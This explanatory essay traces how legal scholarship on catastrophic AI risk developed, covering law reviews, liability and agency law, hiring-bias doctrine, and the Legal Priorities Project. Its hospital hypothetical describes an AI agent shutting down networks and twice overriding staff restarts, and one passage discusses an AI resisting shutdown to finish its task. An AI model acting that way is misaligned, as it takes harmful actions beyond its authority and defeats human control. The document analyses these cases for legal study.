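# How legal scholarship came to frame catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence

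## The legal tools and institutions in the debate

Legal scholarship on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) consists of articles, policy papers and draft rules about how law could prevent or respond to mass death or very large economic loss caused by AI systems. Until about 2019, legal scholars writing about AI focused mainly on privacy, discrimination in uses such as hiring, and accountability for machine decisions. By 2026, a sizeable group of law professors, think tanks and institutes treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, but they disagreed about which part of the law should deal with it. Some would make AI companies pay the victims. Others want a government body to test or license the most capable systems before release. A third group starts from agency law, the long-established rules about people who act on someone else's behalf. Legislators wrote bills on the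 same danger during the same years, and how much the scholars influenced those bills depends partly on how legal scholarship works.

### Law reviews

American law professors publish mostly in law reviews, scholarly journals that law schools subsidise and law students edit. Friedman (2018), in *Fixing Law Reviews*, cites a directory of 563 student-edited journals in the United States. The students decide what to publish, usually without asking an expert in the field. Most incoming articles editors have studied law for only twenty months, according to *The Law Review Project* (2018), a qualified defence of the system. An author sends the same manuscript to many journals at once and, when one makes an offer, uses it to press higher-ranked journals to make a better one quickly. Fagan, in *The Coming Law Review Shortage*, estimates that there are roughly 5,000 submissions a year for about 5,600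 places. Nearly every article can therefore be published somewhere, but individual journals receive far more than they can print; the George Washington Law Review reported more than 2,500 submissions for eight places. With so many manuscripts to read, editors rely on the author's name and school.

Publication in a prestigious law review is thus weak evidence that specialists found an argument sound. It is better evidence that the citations are accurate, because student editors check them against the sources, which few faculty-run journals do. Friedman, who wants the system overhauled, grants that authors also get criticism from the colleagues thanked in the opening footnote and from people who read the draft online.

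Most law professors post a manuscript on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), an online archive of preprints, before they submit it anywhere. Colleagues respond to the draft, and many authors rewrite it after a journal has accepted it, sometimes in fundamental ways. These drafts matter for tracing an idea because the argument may have circulated for months before the printed version appears. A bill that predates the published article may have come after its draft.

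Law review articles also customarily describe a problem, analyse the existing law, and then propose a reform, traditionally in Part IV. Simonson and Rahman (2026), in *The Part IV Problem in Legal Scholarship*, call this proposal a de facto requirement. They point to leaked memos from student editors at the Harvard Law Review, whose assessment form asked whether an article's proposed solutions were "reasonably feasible". They argue that this pressure leads authors to propose small, practicable fixes for very large problems. They were not writing about AI, but their criticism fits a scholar who argues that a technology could kill millions and must then propose something a court or legislature might adopt soon. This pressure may help explain why so much of the writing on AI catastrophe adapts existing doctrines.

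It is unclear whether anyone outside universities reads the proposals. Friedman cites a study that found that 43 percent of law review articles had no citations. Simonson and Rahman think lawyers and policymakers do use such articles, "albeit modestly".

### Think tanks and law-reform institutes

A legal think tank employs researchers to advise the people who make and apply law. It can publish at any time without a student editor's approval, and can send a legislator's staff a two-page memo or a draft clause in the week they need it. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a description of its own work, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) promises to turn "vague wish lists into concrete text". However, nobody outside a think tank has to approve its papers, and it depends on its funders in a way that a tenured professor does not. The same people often work in both think tanks and universities,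 so a single argument can appear as a memo and as a law review article.

Law-reform institutes are much slower, and their texts carry more weight. The best known, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It publishes three kinds of text (American Law Institute, 2025). Restatements, which it writes mainly for courts, set out judge-made law as it stands or as a court might properly state it. Principles mostly address legislatures, government agencies and private organisations, but can address courts when an area is so new that little law exists. Model Codes, such as the Uniform Commercial Code, are draft statutes.

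Every American Law Institute text starts as a draft by one or more Reporters, most of them law professors. A panel of Advisers and a group of volunteer members comment on the draft, which becomes the institute's position only when both its Council and its membership, voting at an annual meeting, have approved it. The vote does not cover the Reporters' Notes, where the Reporters discuss their sources. A professor who acts as Reporter can thus put an idea before judges under the institute's name, if several hundred lawyers accept it. The institute opened a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024 (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). A Canadian counterpart, the British Columbia Law Institute, has already finished one. It began more than a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and published its report in May 2024, after two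 years of work by a committee of lawyers, engineers, physicians and computer scientists (Blue, 2024, *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*).

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in a wider sense that many writers on the subject use, of the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to harm or set back civilisation "at the global scale". Its examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies.

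State legislators use a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. New York has since adopted the same definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The events that scholars and legislators call catastrophic may therefore differ in size by a factor of a million.

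The size of a disaster determines which legal tools can work. A lawsuit for damages needs a living claimant, a defendant with money and a functioning court. A disaster that kills sixty people leaves all three in place. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if an AI system killed a million people, any award that compensated the victims would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". A company worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. After human extinction, there would be no one left to compensate. A law meant to address existential risk therefore has to apply earlier, either by controlling what companies may release or by charging them for danger before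 the worst has happened.

### One accident under three bodies of law

A hypothetical case shows how the main legal tools differ. A software company sells a hospital group an AI agent to protect the group's network. The agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, mistakes a burst of ordinary traffic for a cyberattack. It shuts down the network in nine hospitals and twice reverses the staff's attempts to restart it, and sixty patients die.

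Under tort law, an injured person, or the family of someone who died, can seek money from whoever is responsible. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The families would have to prove that the company owed the patients care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused the deaths. Weil argues that courts examine such failures narrowly. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether the software company ran the customary tests, but probably not whether anyone should have put such an agent in charge of a hospital network. If the company did everything customary, the families could well lose. Weil is arguing for stricter rules, and a narrow account of negligence helps that argument. A judge might still find that the company failed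 to take reasonable care, even on a narrow view, if the agent had no working manual override.

Under strict liability the company pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this standard to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The families would no longer need to prove that the company made a mistake, but they would need to persuade the court that running such an agent is abnormally dangerous and that the deaths resulted from the danger that makes it so. Because the company would have to pay even for accidents that reasonable care doesn't prevent, it would also have reason to consider whether the product is worth selling yet. Under a negligence standard, it could stop once its precautions met the accepted standard of care.

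Courts can add punitive damages, which are money beyond compensation, meant to punish or deter. They ordinarily reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, such as a company selling the agent after its engineers had watched it override restarts in testing. Weil would extend them to accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse.

So far this section has treated the AI agent as a product. Agency law raises the question of whose act the shutdown was. It governs relationships in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract that an agent signs with proper authority binds the principal, and an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a technician employed by the company had carelessly shut down the hospitals, the company would owe damages even if its managers had chosen and trained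 the technician with care. Lawyers have traditionally treated software as a tool, which leaves the families to look for a person who was careless. If courts treated the program more like the technician, they could hold its principal liable for its conduct, but they would first have to decide whether the principal was the company that built and sold the program or the hospital group that set it to work.

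In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, eight law professors describe the alignment problem as another version of the principal-agent problem (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The principal-agent problem is the economists' term for the difficulty of getting people to serve the interests of those they act for. It covers far more than the doctrines of agency law, so a scholar can accept the comparison without wanting courts to treat software as an employee.

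Administrative law, not agency law, governs what government agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may do and how they may do it.

In the hospital case, administrative law determines whether a government body could have required tests before the company sold the agent. An agency can require tests only if a legislature has given it that power by statute. It must also follow set procedures, which for a new rule usually means publishing a proposal and considering the public's comments. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the rule down. Congress gave the FDA power to keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The FDA probably has no such power over software that guards a hospital's network, so without a new statute the company could have sold the agent untested.

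A new statute would raise its own legal problems. Arbel and colleagues ask how Congress could let an agency adapt its rules under the major questions doctrine, by which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political importance. They also ask whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a "taking" of property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. Rules like these, which apply before any harm occurs, are called ex ante regulation. Damages are paid afterwards, although the prospect of paying them may make a company careful in advance. Even Weil, who prefers liability, would consider FDA-style approval as a fallback if small accidents proved too rare to warn of large ones.

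### Evidence that scholarship influenced a bill

When a bill contains something that a professor once proposed, it is tempting to credit the professor. The evidence for such a claim comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Drafting or consultation: the scholar wrote part of the text, or the bill's sponsors consulted the scholar about it. Where the only witness is the scholar, some caution is in order.
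2. Testimony: the scholar spoke for the bill at a hearing. Legislators then certainly heard the argument, but sponsors tend to invite witnesses who already agree with them, and the text may have been finished by that time.
3. Citation: the bill or its official record cites the work. This proves that somebody on the staff knew of it, though staff can add a citation to support a decision that the sponsor has already made.
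4. Resemblance: the ideas in the bill and in the article are merely alike.

The official record includes the findings that open many bills and the analyses that committee staff write for members. In its 2025 act, the California Legislature's findings cite the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and the recommendations in its policy report. This shows that the Legislature cited the report, but not that it relied on every article in the report's footnotes. Scholars are also seldom the only people talking to a legislator. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the same bill goes through the definitions one by one and records which industry groups opposed the text unless the sponsor amended it.

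Resemblance between a bill and a scholarly proposal is the least reliable evidence of influence. With some 5,000 manuscripts a year, most of them ending in a proposal, almost any bill will resemble one of them. A scholar and a legislative aide may also have borrowed separately from the same model, such as drug approval or the rules for nuclear accidents. Legislators copy one another too. New York's governor signed that state's frontier AI law in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the state's own term for the harms with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley, so any scholarly influence on that definition would have to be traced through California's legislature.

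## Before 2019: privacy, bias and a few warnings of catastrophe

Before 2019, most legal scholars who wrote about AI studied systems that companies and governments were already using, such as software that ranked job applicants, scored defendants for judges or steered cars. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) listed for newcomers the questions that academics and policymakers had given sustained attention: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and lost jobs. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy.

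Justice and equity was perhaps the most developed area. Some of Calo's examples are products that work badly for part of the population. One camera wrongly displayed a warning that a Taiwanese-American blogger had blinked, and a translation program turned a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. The stakes were higher when officials relied on software to decide whom to police, whom to parole and how long to keep someone in prison. Such software was often opaque, because its makers claimed its workings as trade secrets and because some kinds of machine learning could predict an outcome without giving a reason. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case about a sentencing score, Wisconsin's highest court held that the defendant could dispute the score but not the algorithm that produced it. Danielle Citron had argued in 2008 that automated decisions threaten due process,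 the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Privacy scholars worried about what software could infer. A grocery bill and a record of lunch stops reveal little to a human reader, but a program with enough data about other people can draw intimate conclusions from them. American constitutional law gave people little protection against such inferences. Courts had held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they do in public, or in much of the information they hand to a third party such as a telephone company. Facial recognition and location tracking made both rules harder to justify. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court required a warrant before police attached a GPS tracker to a car for continuous monitoring, and five Justices worried about how much long-term tracking of public movements reveals.

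Robots and driverless cars raised questions about accidents. Members of Congress wanted to welcome driverless cars once they were safer than human drivers. Calo thought this standard too vague, because it did not specify whether the human driver's car had modern safety features or which driving conditions counted. Another question was whether the government, an independent body or the manufacturer should test the cars. If a machine behaved in a way nobody had predicted, courts might struggle to decide who should pay. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish feared that armies would keep a soldier in charge of an automated weapons system mainly so that somebody could take the blame.

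### A hiring algorithm under Title VII

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) shows particularly well how these scholars worked. It examines what happens when an employer lets software choose its staff and the software turns out to disfavour a legally protected group. Barocas and Selbst posted a draft on SSRN in August 2014, and the California Law Review published the article in 2016. Readers have since downloaded it almost 40,000 times.

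The statute at issue, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employment discrimination and allows two main kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment case, the worker argues that the employer discriminated on purpose. In a disparate impact case, the worker argues that a practice which looks neutral, such as a height requirement, shuts out a protected group without sufficient justification. Software seldom discriminates because a programmer wanted it to, so Barocas and Selbst considered disparate impact the victims' best hope. Civil rights groups still value the doctrine because it lets people challenge an unfair system without proving anyone's intent, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) stresses.

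In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst explained step by step to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, how discrimination can enter when a company uses software to choose staff, for example for a call centre. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) identifies four points at which this can happen.

The company must first define a good employee by something it can measure, such as calls answered per hour or months before quitting. Reasonable people would choose different measures, and each choice may help or hurt different groups. If the company counts months of unbroken service, for instance, it may mark down women who took leave to have children.

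The program then analyzes the records of past employees to find which details distinguish the good ones. If earlier managers consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, the program learns to reject them too, because it has no other standard against which to check the managers' decisions. The records may also include too few members of some group. If a handful of older employees do the job well but have different credentials from the many younger ones, the program will learn to look for the younger employees' credentials. Even accurate records can mislead, since people may perform worse in a workplace that is hostile to them.

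A third problem is a lack of detail in the data. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, although it may reveal little about skill at the job. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious colleges at lower rates, so a program that relies on the college's name will overlook capable members of those groups more often. Better information exists, but unlike the college's name, it costs money.

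The last problem arises even when the software works well. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can also indicate race. Evolv stopped using it, but other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst found no obvious rule for how closely a factor may track race before an employer should drop it, or for how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

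An employer could also exploit such a detail deliberately, to hide its prejudice behind a neutral-looking model. Barocas and Selbst considered this the lesser danger, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little need of an expensive model to hide it.

Suppose that rejected applicants sue the call centre. They must first show that the software rejects their group disproportionately, and Barocas and Selbst assume that they can. The company may then defend the software as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Courts disagree about how strict this standard is. Some require only a manifest relationship between the trait and the job, or a significant correlation with performance. The EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests call for employers to validate a test by showing with data that its results predict important parts of the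 work. If the company's defence succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the company's purpose but that the company refuses to adopt.

The doctrine fails at the second stage. Data mining is a search for details that predict performance, and validation is a test of whether they do. A company that chose software for its predictive power therefore already has most of its defence. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of data mining unless there were a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious.

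Their testimony divides harmful models into those that predict too well and those that don't predict well enough. The commuting model is of the first kind. It correctly predicts who will quit, and it hurts black applicants because of where people live. A court can ask whether staying in the job matters enough to justify selecting for it, but if the answer is yes, the court has little legal ground to object to the model.

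Applicants may be unable to show that a model is inaccurate, though the law should deal more easily with such a model because the less discriminatory alternative is to repair it. If supervisors unfairly gave disabled workers low ratings, a model that predicts low ratings for disabled applicants will look accurate when the company checks it against those same ratings. A court may see the unequal results but be unable to find their cause. If the company bought the software from a vendor and has no access to its workings, it is hard to prove that the company "refuses" to make a repair it cannot make. Courts could catch more faulty models by requiring that a hiring test measure a true minimum requirement of the job. Barocas and Selbst thought this would "all but halt" data mining in employment, and they did not want that because they believed careful use of data could reduce human prejudice.

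Their pessimism depends on courts applying the lenient version of business necessity. It was also a prediction based on older cases and the computer science literature, and they cite no lawsuit in their testimony in which a court had judged a hiring model. The argument remains persuasive because the test itself excuses unequal results when a selection method predicts performance, which makes it poorly suited to a technology designed for prediction.

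They suggested modest remedies to the EEOC. The agency should hire technical experts, and employers should learn about the risks. They also pointed out that employers can change the workplace as well as how they select workers. People whom the model predicts will quit might stay if they had more training or family-friendly hours.

The article goes further and calls for reexamining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean, because two theories of anti-discrimination law conflict. Under the anticlassification theory, the law should stop employers from sorting people by race or sex, while under the antisubordination theory, it should improve the position of groups that others have kept down. An employer who adjusts a model's results to help black applicants serves the second aim by treating applicants differently by race, which the first theory forbids. Later scholars proposed smaller changes.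 *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, for example, would have courts ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a correlation instead of whether the correlation is statistically significant, because even trivial correlations can be significant in a very large data set.

### Why scholars chose these problems

Barocas and Selbst could work from a statute, decades of court decisions, an enforcement agency and a plausible plaintiff. Scholars of sentencing software had *Loomis*, and scholars of surveillance had *Jones*. Legal scholars learn to work from such material, which also makes it easier to write the proposal that customarily ends an article. Someone writing about human extinction in 2015 had no case or statute to analyse.

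The scholars' training also inclined them toward privacy and bias. When the draft appeared, the law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed it for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work. He saw it as the meeting of two schools of internet scholarship, one at New York University around the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and the other at Princeton around the computer scientist Ed Felten. Barocas had written a doctorate in media and communication at New York University before moving to Princeton. Selbst was an electrical engineer turned lawyer, with a fellowship in privacy research. Calo had written for years about privacy and robots and had co-founded We Robot, an annual conference on robots and law. Such meetings, including the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, gave young scholars writing about surveillance or bias an audience and likely collaborators. There was no comparable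 circle of lawyers interested in AI catastrophe.

Legislators gave scholars little reason to look further ahead. Calo searched for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016. Calo's inventory included questions because people were already studying them, an approach that tends to reproduce the existing agenda. Calo warned readers that the selection was idiosyncratic.

This agenda continued after 2019. In the Stanford Law Review Online, Kim and Eisler (2026) still cite Barocas and Selbst on how data mining produces discriminatory results. Work on AI as a general danger developed more slowly. As late as 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) complained in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that legal scholars had "offered little" to the debate about regulating AI as a technology, and had left it to computer scientists and technologists.

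### The few who wrote about catastrophe

People outside law had been studying the subject for some time. *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's study of lawyers who work on existential risk, traces the field to an academic community centred on Oxford that began its research about two decades earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 article. According to Bliss, the movement entered law and politics only in the early 2020s. In the meantime, legal scholars published books on catastrophe in general, including Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), and a very few articles about AI in particular.

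*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis 2010), an essay in the Northwestern University Law Review's online supplement, took seriously the possibility that machines would equal and then surpass human intelligence, which the New York Times had discussed the year before. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern, argued that whether such machines threatened people would depend on what kind of AI people built. He wanted the government to support research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not endanger humans.

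McGinnis gave a second reason for spending public money on AI. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fast-advancing fields would bring their own dangers, and AI was the only new technology that could help people analyse the risks and benefits of them all. Faster progress in AI might therefore make the world safer, provided that the AI was friendly.

McGinnis rejected the legal tools that later scholars would debate. He considered it infeasible to give up AI research or to regulate the kinds of AI that seemed harmful. He argued that AI was already central to military power, so a country that held back would "empower the worst nations on earth". This objection is strongest against a ban by one country alone. It is weaker against holding a company liable when its commercial product injures customers, since such a rule need not restrict military research. The case for subsidies also depends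 on officials being able to tell research on friendly AI from other AI research. If they cannot, the money may speed up AI of every kind.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, took nearly the opposite view of regulation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. He begins with the features that make AI hard to regulate, starting with autonomy, foreseeability and causation, which he groups together. In a negligence case, a company is normally liable only for the kind of harm it could have foreseen. If an autonomous system finds a course of action that its designers never imagined, they can argue that nobody could have foreseen the result, and the victim may receive no compensation. Scherer then turns to control, which is closer to the fear of catastrophe because harm may keep growing after people notice it if they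 cannot redirect or stop the system.

Scherer proposed regulating AI indirectly through "differential tort liability", in which the law treats some AI systems more severely than others when they cause harm. A legislature could hold one group of developers strictly liable and another liable only for negligence. Companies could sell a system without the government's permission, but they would have a financial reason to qualify for the milder rule. The approach avoids much of McGinnis's objection because it prohibits nothing. Like every scheme that relies on damages, it is weak against disasters so large that the company could not pay for the harm.

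Scherer (2017) also described one way rules could develop without a legislature. If an industry reaches a real consensus and writes it down as a standard, courts can adopt the standard as part of the duty of care. A company that ignored it could then lose a negligence case. Scherer's example was an effort by the IEEE, an engineers' association, which had published a draft on the ethical design of autonomous systems in December 2016.

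Calo had served on the law committee of the same IEEE project and was more doubtful about what such documents could achieve. Calo wrote that companies prefer ethical standards to binding rules because they can change or ignore the standards without penalty. Ethical codes can also break the law. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a "canon of ethics" that prohibited certain bidding practices. Scherer's account answers part of Calo's criticism, since companies can be penalized for ignoring a standard that courts adopt. But companies could still write an undemanding standard, which would then protect them in court.

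Scherer was linked to people worried about human extinction through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology. The institute published a profile of Scherer before the article was in print and later hosted slides from one of Scherer's talks. The profile nevertheless opens with the everyday question of who is responsible when an automated system goes wrong, and the law available to answer it was the law of accidents.

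### Calo on the "AI apocalypse"

Calo's 2017 inventory ends with a few pages on whether AI could destroy humanity. By then Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had called AI a grave threat, and Bostrom had made the best-known argument for that fear in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Calo called the fear "oddly tenacious" and answered that AI posed no existential threat, at least in anything like the foreseeable future. He relied both on claims about the technology of 2017 and on arguments that would apply to any technology, and later events have affected the two differently.

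Calo first argued that researchers had no path to a machine that could rival people across all domains. After early attempts to build a general reasoning machine failed, AI had succeeded by focusing on single tasks, such as playing chess, converting speech to text or identifying precancerous moles. A program that could beat every human at chess might be useless for anything else. Calo wrote that nothing in the literature suggested a way to model the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. The Australian computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams had told Calo that after six decades of research, robots were about as smart as insects. Calo also reported a mainstream view that machines able to form an intention to harm were hundreds of years away.

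Calo also claimed that the warnings came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had never worked in the field. He weakened this claim by conceding in a footnote that Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, shared the concern, and by mentioning that he had heard established computer scientists describe some version of the doomsday scenario at several events.

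Calo then considered three ways in which AI might kill everyone.

- AI might do it on purpose. Calo considered this science fiction and cited the view of Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, that intelligence does not bring with it a desire to dominate.
- AI might do it by accident, while pursuing some arbitrary goal. In Bostrom's example, a very powerful machine with the task of making paperclips destroys the Earth to get the materials. Calo found it unlikely that a system could be so primitive that it pursued a single assigned goal and yet so advanced that it could outwit all of humanity.
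- People might use AI to do it. This worried Calo more, and the essay mentions attacks on nuclear security, market manipulation and misinformation that incites violence. Even so, the path from such attacks to extinction was narrow and "for now the stuff of graphic novels".

Finally, Calo argued that AI was already harming people, and that policymakers who concentrated on a remote threat would have less time and money for present problems. Borrowing a phrase from Barocas, Calo called the possible result an "AI Policy Winter", by analogy with the collapse of research funding in the late 1980s. But Calo conceded that the threat perhaps deserved some attention if there was even a remote chance of so great a loss.

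Later progress disproved the claim that there was no path to broad ability. By 2023 a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had passed the Uniform Bar Exam and, as Bliss notes, scored in the 88th percentile on the law school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of a general graduate admission test, although nobody had built it for any of these exams. Models have become far more capable since. Calo's sentence about lower mammals may still be literally true, because models cannot do everything a mouse can. But it was a poor guide to what was coming, because researchers reached broad ability without first modelling an animal's mind. Calo's list of the seven companies with by far the greatest AI capabilities also became outdated. It included IBM and Apple, while OpenAI appeared only in a footnote, as a well-funded nonprofit that hoped to democratise AI.

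The claim that only outsiders were worried is also out of date. Bliss reports that the three most-cited AI researchers signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority". In a survey Bliss cites, about half of AI experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 5 percent or more. These estimates are guesses and could be wrong. But Calo had cited experts' lack of concern as evidence that the danger was remote, and many experts are now concerned.

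Calo's objection to the paperclip story assumed that a mind able to defeat humanity would be too sophisticated to hold on to a trivial goal. Those who fear such an accident reply that a machine can get better at reaching goals without getting better at choosing them, and that it might resist being switched off simply because it could not otherwise finish its task. This reply also answers LeCun, since it does not require any desire to dominate. The dispute is about how capable systems come to have goals, so better models with higher examination scores do not by themselves refute Calo.

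Legislators now take deliberate misuse much more seriously than Calo did. California's 2025 act on frontier models covers help with biological weapons. But the act's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction, so a legislator could support it and still agree with Calo that misuse is unlikely to end humanity.

The argument from opportunity cost, which Calo developed in a later essay, never depended on the state of the technology. It assumes that attention to one danger takes attention from another. Legislators apparently feel the same pressure. An advocate Bliss interviewed said that lawmakers who hear about existential risk often ask how they can think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

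## 2019 to 2022: the Legal Priorities Project and its choice of AI

McGinnis and Scherer each wrote about dangerous AI more or less alone. The first organisation of lawyers devoted to existential risk, the Legal Priorities Project, came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. Until then the movement had seen little use for lawyers. One of the people Bliss interviewed summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". The movement usually advised law students to take a well-paid job and give money to effective charities.

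Members of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School had the idea for the Legal Priorities Project in autumn 2018, according to *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, a post by Jonas Freund (then Jonas Schuett) that announced the project in August 2020. The organisation, now called LawAI, dates its origins to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the law school and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Freund. The founders were not among the American scholars who had written about privacy and bias. The announcement listed Winter at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City; Martínez at MIT; Freund at Goethe University Frankfurt; and O'Keefe at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group.

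In their first large piece of work, the research agenda *Legal Priorities Research* (2021), Winter, Schuett and colleagues argue that legal scholars should choose carefully which of the world's problems to work on, but neglect this choice. They propose projects in four areas: AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research about research. Extreme climate change, one of the four areas announced a few months earlier, was no longer among them. They name space governance and animal law as candidates for later. The agenda was based on longtermism, the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the distant future go well, but Winter did not think the method depended on it. He told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that other scholars could rank problems differently, but should "be explicit about how and why".

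The project's founders started from the largest problems they could find and then asked whether law could do anything about them. Legal scholars usually start from existing law and ask how it treats a new technology, as Barocas and Selbst did. The founders' approach let them write about human extinction without a court case on the subject, and they could change topics whenever their estimates of the largest problems changed.

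### Bliss's study of the project

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 of the project's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, including the weekly meetings of the whole team, and read its internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people from the project and elsewhere in the movement, who between them worked full time for eighteen organisations. He asked how they had come to care about existential risk, what their organisations were like to work in, and which legal strategies they favoured. The research took three years in all, and he went to more than twenty conferences and workshops.

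Bliss's study is an ethnography, which develops a theory from close observation rather than testing a hypothesis. It provides good evidence of how the members argued and explained their decisions. But Bliss observed no second group of lawyers for comparison, so the study can't show that the members' decisions were better than anyone else's.

Bliss also says that he began as an outside observer and became an active participant in discussions of strategy. He kept attending the project's meetings after the formal observation ended. He generally agrees that existential risk matters and that the group was responding usefully. He presented his early findings to the team several times and invited the people he had studied to comment on a draft. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as a research affiliate.

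Ethnographers often become members of the groups they study, and Bliss concedes that this can make them too kind to those groups. He thinks the project's habit of inviting criticism reduced this danger, but his evidence for the habit is his own observation, which sympathy would also affect. His counts of meetings and reports of internal documents deserve more trust than his praise, such as his claim that the group questioned its assumptions far more than academics do. Other writers he cites have argued that the existential risk community is unwelcoming to some kinds of dissent.

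### From engineered pandemics to AI

Bliss calls the group's way of making decisions the "priorities methodology". Members took it from effective altruism, and it has two stages.

In the first stage they choose a problem. They begin with no commitment to any cause and discuss what they ultimately value. Many spoke of maximising well-being, but most were reluctant to embrace utilitarianism completely, and some described themselves as "2/3 utilitarian". They then rank problems by three criteria:

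- Importance: how many people a problem affects, and how badly.
- Neglect: how little attention it already receives. If many capable people are working on a problem, one more lawyer will probably add less.
- Tractability: whether anyone can reduce the problem at an acceptable moral cost.

In the second stage, the project's members worked backward from their goal. In an internal document, they described this goal as a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", but admitted that this was "far too vague to guide our decision-making". So they asked what would have to happen first. Policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. Before that, the project would need to build relationships with policymakers and encourage its affiliates to take government jobs. Before that, it would need contacts at organisations already doing advocacy, which it could start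 making right away.

Members also compared each proposed action with what would happen if they did nothing. When the United Nations was preparing a declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change the text and what else they could do with the same time. Such deliberation is unusual among lawyers who work for social causes. Bliss cites a 2008 study by the law professor Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14 percent of public interest law organisations used extensive formal processes to make such decisions.

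The project used this method when it moved to AI. Early in Bliss's study, the team concentrated on engineered pandemics because they could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying them little attention, and there was evidence that lawsuits could help, for example against laboratories with unsafe practices. The team considered AI highly important and neglected too, but less tractable. When opportunities for legal and political action on AI later appeared, the team judged it more tractable and shifted its attention to it. Members made such decisions in long group discussions, including at a three-day retreat that Bliss attended.

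The change was less abrupt than this suggests, because AI had been first on the project's list of causes since 2020 and the shift was in where the members spent their time. In LawAI's own account, which has a different emphasis, the group explored several problems, became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time", and saw a gap in rigorous legal research on it. Bliss relies on internal documents from the period, so his version is probably closer to what the members thought then. Neither account rules out more ordinary influences, such as donors' interests or the expertise of the people the project had already hired.

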